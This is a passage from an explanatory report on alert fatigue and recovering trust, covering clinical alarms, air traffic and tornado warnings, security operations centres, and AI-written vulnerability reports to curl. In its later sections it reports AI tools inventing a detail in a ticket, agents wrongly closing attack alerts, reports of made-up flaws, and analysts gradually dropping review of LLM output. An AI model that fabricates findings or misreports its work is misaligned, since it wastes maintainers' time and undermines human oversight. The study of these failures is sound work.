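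In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the introduction of a manual on managing alarms and 46.9% after it. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without looking into it did not count. Compliance improved, but the nurses may have learned a better routine without coming to trust the alarms more.

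### Reminders and drug alerts

Doctors also get written alerts from electronic health records. These include reminders, such as when a patient is due for a vaccine, and drug alerts, such as when two medicines interact. Clinicians can accept an alert or override (dismiss) it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

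Ancker and colleagues considered two possible explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded by too many uninformative alerts, or they might lose interest in any alert after seeing it often enough. To test the second idea, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders. If repetition alone wore people down, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder followed that pattern, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three showed no clear pattern. By contrast, in an earlier trial that they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

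The overload explanation fit the data better. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

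These figures come closer than most to separating volume from precision. Reminders per visit measure volume, and the share of repeats is a proxy for precision, since nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand to see which were useful. Both volume and precision seem to matter. But the figures come mostly from comparing clinicians, so they describe how people respond to worse alerts, not what happens when alerts improve.

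If the link between repeated reminders and lower acceptance were entirely causal, removing all repeats would raise a typical clinician's acceptance rate from 19% to about 34%. That is probably too optimistic, because clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time also overrode 88% of its repeats. Removing alerts that clinicians nearly always reject raises the acceptance rate even if their attitudes don't change.

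The same arithmetic affects the before-and-after result on drug alerts that Ancker and colleagues cite. Simpao and colleagues worked at a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate then fell from 93% to 86%, so their acceptance rate doubled from 7% to 14%. That could happen without pharmacists treating any alert differently. If they had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then retired 500 that they had always overridden, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500, or 14%. Trust has recovered only if pharmacists accept a larger share of the alerts that existed both before and after the change.

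Asking clinicians how tired they are of alerts does not solve this problem. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts in their records system were not effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue". Reported fatigue could fall because a hospital's alerts had improved, or because its staff had stopped relying on them.

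### Replacing a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use software to catch it early. One 285-bed community hospital had an alert that appeared whenever a patient had at least two general signs of inflammation and one sign of a failing organ. Clinicians found it irritating, partly because it kept returning after they had ruled sepsis out. The hospital replaced it with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which used past patients' records to learn the patterns that precede sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues then interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, 2022).

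Of these hospital records, this one is closest to the SOC analyst's situation, because staff had worked with a poor alert for a long time before getting a better one, TREWS. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by rules like the old ones had sepsis. With TREWS, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. All 20 interviewees preferred TREWS, and most had used it for at least several months.

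It is harder to tell whether their behaviour recovered, because there were no records of alerts from the old system to compare with. The interviewees used TREWS in their daily work, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had given up on sepsis alerts altogether. Some of the researchers had helped to deploy TREWS, which may have made interviewees more polite about it.

Besides improving precision, the hospital introduced TREWS with a new name, a new interface, training sessions, and developers who answered questions and adjusted the system in response to complaints. These changes gave clinicians good reason to set aside the old system's record and judge the new alerts afresh. Users get no such signal when an engineer rewrites detection rules without telling them.

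The interviews suggest that trust grew as clinicians watched what the system did with different kinds of patients and listened to colleagues who recommended it. Few cared how the model worked. The developers had also made the system wait to alert until a patient showed symptoms that clinicians could verify at the bedside. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act on earlier alerts, one suggestion was seeing a case in which they had dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. People who ignore alerts miss this information because of the observation trap.

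Later records from the same system cover five hospitals over two years. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) analyzed them in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* and found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to deal with the next one, and more likely to confirm it when the patient did have sepsis.

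This fits the idea that using a good monitor builds trust in it, but it could also happen if nobody learned anything. If half the clinicians always opened alerts and the other half never did, past use would predict future use perfectly. To test whether experience changes clinicians, a study would have to make reluctant ones open a few alerts, for example by a rule or random assignment.

The Epic Sepsis Model, another widely used alert, shows why a new version may not restore trust. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and that the model did much worse when judged only on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Many of its true alerts may therefore have only confirmed what clinicians already suspected. Such alerts would probably do little to rebuild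 trust, because in the image-recognition experiment by Yang, Schemanske and Searle, a success raised trust more when the person would otherwise have been wrong.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk score 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. Precision was still low and there were many alerts, because most patients don't have sepsis.

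An alert's precision depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, but precision per prediction was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital could quote the first figure when it announces the update, while its nurses experience something much closer to the second. Staff who still expected most of these alerts to be false would be well calibrated.

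The 13% and the 89% for TREWS come from different hospitals and count different actions, and nobody in the comparison moved from one system to the other. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that a better alert regains clinicians' trust.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

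Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them, so Wickens and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. They compared only five facilities and could have overlooked a modest effect. But they also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared because they were watching the traffic themselves, which would explain the absence of an effect. Like the nurses who went quickly to actionable alarms, the controllers could respond well without trusting the monitor.

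This is mildly encouraging for the SOC, because the analyst's repaired monitor also has a precision of about 53%, and professionals evidently worked well at that level. But nothing suggests that these controllers had first spent a year with 5% precision. They had not stopped responding to alerts, so their experience can't show how that response recovers.

The alerts in other air traffic records were much worse, but controllers' responses to them are hard to judge. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and how soon controllers responded. An unanswered alert was therefore more likely to be counted as a nuisance, so the figures can't show whether controllers ignored alerts they should have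 answered. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts got no response, but many were very brief, and a controller may reasonably do nothing about an alert that has already disappeared.

The most extreme case is a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. It raised 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

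Suppose engineers repaired this system so that half of its alerts were true. It would then give about four alerts in 11 months, two true and two false. Recovery takes about 30 alerts for the analyst who discounts old experience. A controller who learned as fast and was on duty for every alert would need about seven years to see that many. When real events are this rare, a repair removes nearly all the alerts from which people could learn that it worked, so controllers would have to hear about the improvement or see it demonstrated.

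### Tornado warnings

Studies of tornado warnings also compare places with different false alarm rates. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take protective action. The studies may disagree because the first counted casualties and the second asked people about their behaviour. Neither followed the same residents as their warnings got better or worse.

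The survey found no relation between how many warnings people believed were false and the actual false alarm rate in their county. If residents don't know how accurate their local warnings are, forecasters could make those warnings much more accurate without changing how anyone responds.

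## Security operations centres: interviews, logs and fieldwork

Analysts in a SOC can learn how accurate their alerts are because they investigate them, whereas most people who hear tornado warnings never find out how accurate those are. The analysts also record their verdicts in ticketing systems that date each entry, so a SOC should be one of the easier places to observe trust recovering. Researchers have studied such records, interviewed analysts and spent months working shifts beside them, but mostly to answer questions other than how trust recovers.

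### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Only five agreed that the tools frequently miss real events, though misses are harder to notice. These numbers are only a rough guide because the samples were small and recruited through the SOCs' managers.

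The interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, which are correct matches with an innocent explanation. For example, an alert may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. Interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers. An analyst who says that 99% of alerts are false positives may therefore mean that 99% of them turn out not to matter, even if the rules work exactly as written, as when a rule that looks for large data transfers at night matches the nightly backup.

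This may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not see false positives as a significant problem. An analyst who blames the backup job rather than the rule for false alerts can think well of the monitor and still expect nothing useful from its next alert. A trust questionnaire would then show little loss of trust, even if the logs showed that analysts were leaving alerts until the afternoon.

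The distinction also affects who can fix the alerts. A vendor can correct a badly written rule for all its customers, but only someone who knows the organisation can tell which transfer is the backup.

Alahmadi and colleagues also found that when analysts check an alert, they start with the tools they consider reliable. So professionals seem to trust some tools more than others, unlike the students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, who seemed to judge their aid as a whole. A repaired monitor can therefore regain trust even if the other tools haven't improved. But analysts may consult it last, and so take longer to find out that it has improved.

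The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target suggests that distrust can spread between tools. A detection system that Target had installed a few months earlier for $1.6 million raised an alert, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alert. If so, much of the scepticism probably came from experience with other tools, since this one was nearly new. But this is a guess about one team's motives, and the team may instead have been busy and overlooked an alert it would have believed.

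### 115 million alerts at one centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% came from successful attacks, at least 27% from failed attacks, and 49% from benign triggers. The precision of the alerts depends on which of these categories count as true positives.

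| What counts as a true alert | Precision | Precision if all benign triggers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Successful and failed attacks | about 27% | about 53% |
| Any correct match, including benign triggers | about 76% | about 53% |

The last column, calculated from the published shares, shows how differently people could experience the same repair. Removing every benign trigger would halve the number of alerts. An analyst who counts failed attacks as true would see precision double to about 53%, close to that of the repaired monitor in the SOC example. An analyst who cares only about successful attacks would see no difference. Under the third definition, precision would fall because the repair removes technically correct alerts.

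The SOC had nine members. If they had shared the alerts equally, each would have had at least 2,600 a day, or about 22 hours of work at thirty seconds per alert. They can't have opened most of them, whatever they thought of the monitor. From 2020, a system also handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the network address responsible. So an unopened alert in a log like this is very weak evidence of distrust.

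True alerts also arrive in bursts. An attacker who broke into a database server in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them of a single type. Over the whole period, Yang and colleagues matched the alerts against 11 successful attacks, four of which the network alerts could not have revealed. The analysts therefore had a chance to detect a successful attack from these alerts about once every seven months.

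The learning models described earlier treat each alert as a separate piece of evidence, but for an analyst, 1,100 alerts about one break-in amount to roughly one piece. An analyst who waits for successful attacks before trusting the monitor again could wait years, even with tens of thousands of alerts arriving every day. Counting failed attacks as evidence that the monitor works could shorten the wait to an afternoon.

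### What happens to the rules

When a detection rule raises too many false positives, maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alert. For example, one rule in a public collection looked for the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software delete and re-create such tasks, so a maintainer added an exclusion to stop the upgrades from triggering the rule.

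*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced what happened to such exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, the collection that contains this rule. Practitioners from many organisations contribute to SigmaHQ, and many security products use its rules. The rules are written in a common format called Sigma, and the collection keeps a dated record of every change.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program to compare successive versions of 2,355 rules, whose detection logic had changed 8,234 times. The program recorded a new exclusion when a rule's exceptions grew and the rest of its logic did not expand to cover more activity. By this count, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider.

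These counts are approximate. One researcher checked a sample of 120 changes by hand, could not classify 27 of them, and confirmed 48 of the 58 exclusions that were clear enough to judge. Even if one in six of the recorded additions is wrong, additions still outnumber withdrawals by more than four to one.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated how long exclusions last using survival analysis, a method that includes unfinished cases by counting each as having lasted at least until now. They estimated that 96.6% of exclusions were still in force after a month, 89.9% after a year and 86.7% after three years. When maintainers withdrew an exclusion, they did so within the first year 76% of the time.

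The choice of method greatly affects the result. In an earlier study of the same rules, Long and Evans found that changes that were later reversed had typically lasted 114.5 hours, just under five days. That figure is correct, but it excludes every change that nobody reversed. A study of trust would have the same problem if it measured recovery time only in analysts who recovered.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. This is the observation trap again, but built into the software. An analyst who ignores alerts about the backup server might still open one out of curiosity, but can't if an exclusion has stopped those alerts.

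The explanation fits both the pattern of early withdrawals and the finding that maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on other rules. But many exclusions may last because they are still correct. For example, the upgrades that set off the rule in 2022 are probably just as harmless today.

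For this reason the study can't measure anyone's trust. It records lasting suppression, meaning that rules stop raising certain alerts and rarely start again. A maintainer who values a rule may add an exclusion so that people keep using it, rather than delete it. The maintainers were also responding to reports from many organisations, not working through one SOC's queue. Only 31% of the new exclusions that could be matched to a single day's change came with a message mentioning something like noise or a false positive. That is ten times the rate for other changes, but the messages are often too short to show why someone made the change.

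As this report uses the terms, an exclusion is closer to a repair than to a loss of trust. The engineer who rewrote the SOC's rules over a weekend probably spent much of the time adding exclusions. The SigmaHQ record therefore contains well over a thousand small, dated improvements in precision, but it doesn't show how anyone responded to the remaining alerts.

Exclusions may also outlast the people who needed them. At one university SOC, student analysts stay for one to two years, while most exclusions in SigmaHQ last more than three. An exclusion could remain in place after everyone who remembers the false alerts has been replaced by people with no reason to distrust the rule.

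### Analysts and their new assistants

The studies that follow analysts over time examine AI assistants, which analysts consult while investigating alerts. Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), over ten months. The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing computer commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. Some analysts kept using the model, but 41% of interactions were one-off conversations.

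That is about seven queries per analyst per month, which is light use for a tool available every working day. The logs can't show why, because an analyst who asks one question and leaves may have found the answer useless or may have needed nothing more.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe something closer to recovery. Two doctoral researchers joined the security team of a multinational company for six months and built LLM tools with its staff, 18 of whom took part in the study. One tool wrote the queries that analysts use to search logs. The company's security vendor had already released its own query builder, which disappointed analysts because it had little information about the organisation's logs.

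The researchers' first version had much the same problem. It relied almost entirely on the vendor's published examples, and it filled in some search terms with generic or invented values. Analysts gave it poor reviews. The researchers then added a separate box for pasting log data, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts said they used the improved version more often, and one thought it was better than the vendor's.

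The tool performed badly, improved and gained users, as a repaired monitor might. But Hahn and colleagues never measured trust, and they report no counts of how often analysts used each version. The analysts had also asked for some of the changes, and the researchers demonstrated new versions at meetings every week or two. The analysts therefore almost certainly noticed the improvement, whereas the analyst in the SOC example has to discover it by opening alerts.

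A poor assistant also does less harm than a poor monitor. It responds only when asked, so an analyst who finds it useless can stop using it and lose nothing, whereas a poor monitor keeps adding alerts to the queue. The poor version of the query builder lasted a few months at most, and nobody had to justify to a manager the time spent on its mistakes.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, kept much better records of use. Over 14 months at a university SOC, two doctoral researchers worked as analysts and built an AI companion. It gathers evidence about an alert from the SOC's systems and drafts the report an analyst needs to close the ticket. For the last four months, other experienced analysts could use it if they wished. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets that the researchers examined in detail.

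Analysts reused at least part of the companion's text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). Reusing the text mostly shows that the drafts saved typing. Keeping the verdict is closer to a measure of trust in the AI's judgement, though analysts may have reached the same verdict independently.

Analysts often disagreed with the companion because they knew the local network. Of the 40 alerts that the companion labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those came from the same rule. The rule had matched a kind of internet connection that looks suspicious on its own but is common on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these connections were, which the companion had no way to look up.

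Adoption changed after the researchers made the evidence easier to check. The companion's first version gave its search results as text, which analysts were unwilling to accept even though it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. On 28 May 2026, the companion began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The table compares its drafts with the reports that analysts filed. Even a report written from scratch should be about 50% similar to the draft, because both describe the same incident.

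| | Before screenshots | After screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 3 | 105 |
| Median similarity of draft and final report | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean similarity | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Reports at least 95% similar to the draft | 1 | 58 |

Three tickets are far too few to compare similarity, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts' low initial use of the companion is more informative. They used it on almost no tickets in the first four weeks, but on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four, with a peak of 65.4% in one week.

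The screenshots don't account for all of this improvement. Analysts could also rewrite the companion's standing instructions to suit their habits, and the researchers added a revised set in July. Median similarity was 98.2% when analysts had written their own instructions and 69.8% when they used the original ones. Part of the weekly variation also came from who was on shift.

If the screenshots did matter, they may have helped because analysts no longer had to rely as much on trust. The companion's searches and reasoning had not changed, but an analyst could now confirm a result at a glance instead of repeating the search. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants who could check alarms likewise ignored far fewer of them. A SOC with a repaired monitor could therefore attach the evidence to each alert, which might get analysts responding again even while they remained doubtful.

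*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. The study recorded attitudes at one time and did not track changes in behaviour, but it shows how acceptance could rise without any improvement in accuracy.

It is hard to say whether analysts at the university trusted the companion too much. The researchers identified one detail that the companion had invented, and the analysts caught it by asking where it had come from. But one of the heaviest users eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to see how often the companion and the analyst were both wrong.

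Each of the three studies took place in a single organisation. At the university, analysts chose whether to use the companion and on which tickets, and three people accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets. In the two embedded studies, the researchers who observed the analysts had also built the tools, so they had a stake in the tools' success, and their colleagues may have judged the results more kindly. Banstola and colleagues could at least check their impressions against the ticket records.

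In these studies, analysts learned to use, and perhaps to trust, unfamiliar assistants. None of the studies follows a source of alerts that lost analysts' trust and then improved. The university's companion helped analysts close alerts faster but did not reduce the proportion that were false positives.

### When an AI closes the alert

An AI agent can also investigate alerts by itself and pass on only those that seem to matter. If this works, analysts receive a small number of much better alerts, which is what a repaired monitor is supposed to provide. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 and found that practitioners mostly described using LLM tools to support their own decisions. They rarely gave the tools full control, partly because they doubted their reliability and partly because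 checking the output took effort.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, heard similar views in interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most wanted assistance rather than automation. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information about what was normal there. But the head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the work, using an LLM to handle alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

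The same person described the change in worry: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In the terms used here, the problem moves from compliance, where analysts decide whether to act on an alert, to reliance, where they decide whether to leave alone the alerts the agent has closed. The manager whose LLM had flagged the backups feared that people would skip a review because the LLM had been working well, then skip another, until it was making the decisions without anyone noticing. That was a prediction, but a few of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed admitted that they did not always check an LLM's output.

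How much this matters depends on how good the agents are, which varies greatly with their design. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them related to an attack. Each agent could search the surrounding logs before closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. Five standard approaches wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They were especially likely to do so when a search returned nothing, which they tended to treat as a sign that nothing was wrong.

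The researchers then designed a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and a small model with freely available weights did nearly as well with the same design. Since the researchers developed the system after studying failures on these same alerts, it may do somewhat worse on other alerts.

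The new system passed on 18.4% of the alerts, and about 95% of those were related to the attack, compared with 18% of the original alerts. An analyst who had stopped answering the old alerts would have good reason to answer these. But attack alerts were unusually common in this scenario. If only 0.01% of alerts were true, as at the supercomputing centre when only successful attacks count as true, the same error rates would give a precision of just under 1%. Out of 24,000 alerts a day, analysts would receive about 270, two or three of them true. They might well answer more alerts than before, but mainly because they had time to.

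Analysts would also struggle to find out whether such an agent deserved their trust. With 0.01% of alerts true, an agent that missed 40.4% of the true ones would wrongly close about one alert in 25,000, and one that missed 3.1% would wrongly close about one in 320,000. An analyst who reopened 100 randomly chosen closed alerts every working day would need about a year, on average, to find a mistake by the first agent and more than a decade to find one by the second. Testing both agents on recorded attacks with known answers, as Tsegai and colleagues did, would reveal the difference far sooner.

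## Software maintainers and AI-written bug reports

SOCs rarely publish the outcomes of their alerts, but Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, writes about the outcomes of the security reports his project receives. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Strangers report suspected vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), and curl's security team checks every report. In 2025 a growing number of these reports were AI-written and worthless. By April 2026, AI had helped to write nearly all of them, and most were accurate.

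The maintainers were in much the same position as the analyst with the repaired monitor. They had learned to expect very little from a stream of warnings, and then the warnings improved without an announcement. These reports differ somewhat from the alerts discussed so far, because a person submits each one. They come from a changing group of people with different AI tools, rather than from one monitor that an engineer repaired.

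### From one in six to one in twenty

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. Around the start of 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 415 reports so far. The team had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, another 77 (19%) were mostly ordinary bugs, and the rest were neither. Bad reports had been easy to spot and discard until then. Stenberg warned that AI would make them more expensive, because a worthless report that looks competent takes longer to reject.

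Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had proved genuine by July. About 20% were obvious "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability, and some members had only three hours a week for curl.

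Stenberg's language got harsher as the reports got worse. In July he wrote of "mind-numbing stupidities". At a conference in February 2026, he called the practice "terror reporting" and said that one in 20 or 30 reports described a real flaw (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

The team nevertheless kept answering. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the team first responded within an hour on average. This is one of very few measures of behaviour in the case, and it shows no sign of a cry-wolf effect. But a first response can be a standard acknowledgement, so the measure doesn't show how carefully anyone then read the report.

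### Back to one in six

The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. It also left HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, and asked people to use GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without resuming payments.

The reports improved after that. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. The table shows Stenberg's published figures, except for the weekly average in the first row, which is calculated from the total.

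| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to end of 2023 | Under 2 a week | 15% |
| 2025 | 2 a week early in the year, 3–4 by September | About 5% or less |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| July 2026 | None accepted | – |
| Mid to late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given |
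| 5 November 2026, one batch from an AI scanner | 45 | 11% |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 0% |

The precision of reports to curl roughly tripled between 2025 and April 2026, but the team's workload did not fall. The number of reports doubled, so the team received about six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities and nearly 80% more reports that were not vulnerabilities. The hospital units described earlier cut the number of alarms without clearly raising their precision. Because curl's report volume rose, any improvement in the maintainers' attitude can't be due to having fewer reports to read.

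How much the reports improved depends on what counts as a true report, as it did for the alerts at the supercomputing centre. Precision only returned to its old level if just vulnerabilities count, but it rose from 34% before 2024 to nearly 60% in 2026 if ordinary bugs count too, because about 43% of the 2026 reports described a real bug that was not a security problem.

Better reports also took longer to deal with. In *The pressure* (26 May 2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working longer hours than ever before and that his wife had voiced concern about them for the first time. Maintainers only have to reject a report of a made-up flaw, but for a real one they have to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. The trust experiments described earlier did not measure this extra work, because their participants had nothing more to do after accepting a correct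 recommendation.

### June to December 2026

The curl project announced in June that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to neglected parts of the code. He had expected a backlog to arrive in August, but he wrote in his weekly email of 23 August that reports were only trickling in three weeks after reopening.

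The pause is another case where response rates would be a poor measure of trust. The team's response rate was zero for a month because the maintainers were exhausted, even though Stenberg had been praising the quality of the reports since April.

On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company, used its new OSS Scanner to report the worst flaw in curl for years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, as Stenberg explained in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). That release came out on 14 October and fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to his email of 16 October.

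Reports then surged again, to about ten a day, according to the email of 24 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded" and announced that from 26 October people should report minor vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where outsiders could help to assess them. He also planned to reject more reports of flaws that could never hurt a real user.

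Stenberg's attitude to Anthropic's tools changed more visibly than his attitude to reports in general. In May, someone scanned curl with the company's Mythos model and sent the team five vulnerabilities labelled "confirmed". The team confirmed one, while three described behaviour already in curl's documentation and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, although he thought AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older ones. But Anthropic's September warning of an important flaw was correct, and curl then joined the company's scanning programme. Stenberg's email of 14 November gives that flaw as the reason.

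The first batch of reports claimed 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three. The remaining report suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg judged the reports high-quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

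In the week to 21 November, the team received eight new reports and confirmed none. This is weak evidence of a decline, because even if each report had a 15% chance of being confirmed, all eight would fail about a quarter of the time. The team had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so its confirmation rates from October onwards are not comparable with earlier ones. By 5 December the scanner had reported 25 more minor findings, which the team put off until after a release due the following Wednesday. Reports had also become harder to count because most now went to GitHub.

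### Why the reports improved

Payment ended, the platform changed twice and AI tools improved, all within a few months. An interrupted time series, which compares the trend before and after a dated change, can't separate the effects of changes this close together. Some of the details help, though.

Stenberg suspected that money attracted the slop, but on 4 February he thought that ending the payments might make little difference. By the end of the month he wrote that the inflow had mostly stopped, though he suspected that the move to GitHub had helped. After the return to HackerOne, volume rose well above its 2025 level with no money on offer, so payment can't have been what kept people sending reports, though it may have attracted the people who sent the worst ones.

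Comparisons with other projects also suggest that payment is not the whole explanation. HackerOne told the curl project that programmes that pay for reports, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen the number of reports stay flat or fall slightly while curl's rose sharply. At the February conference, someone whose project had never paid for reports described a 600% increase in slop.

If better AI tools were the main cause, other projects should have seen the same improvement at about the same time. Stenberg asked on social media in April, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. But he called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed no change had less reason to reply.

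In 2025, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman put the number of AI-hallucinated reports at about one a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week*. In May 2026, TechRadar reported Linus Torvalds's complaint that the kernel's security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had already fixed the bug. Two people are unlikely to invent the same non-existent bug, so having so many duplicates suggests that the reports had become mostly correct. It also shows that a correct report can be worthless to a maintainer who already knows about the bug.

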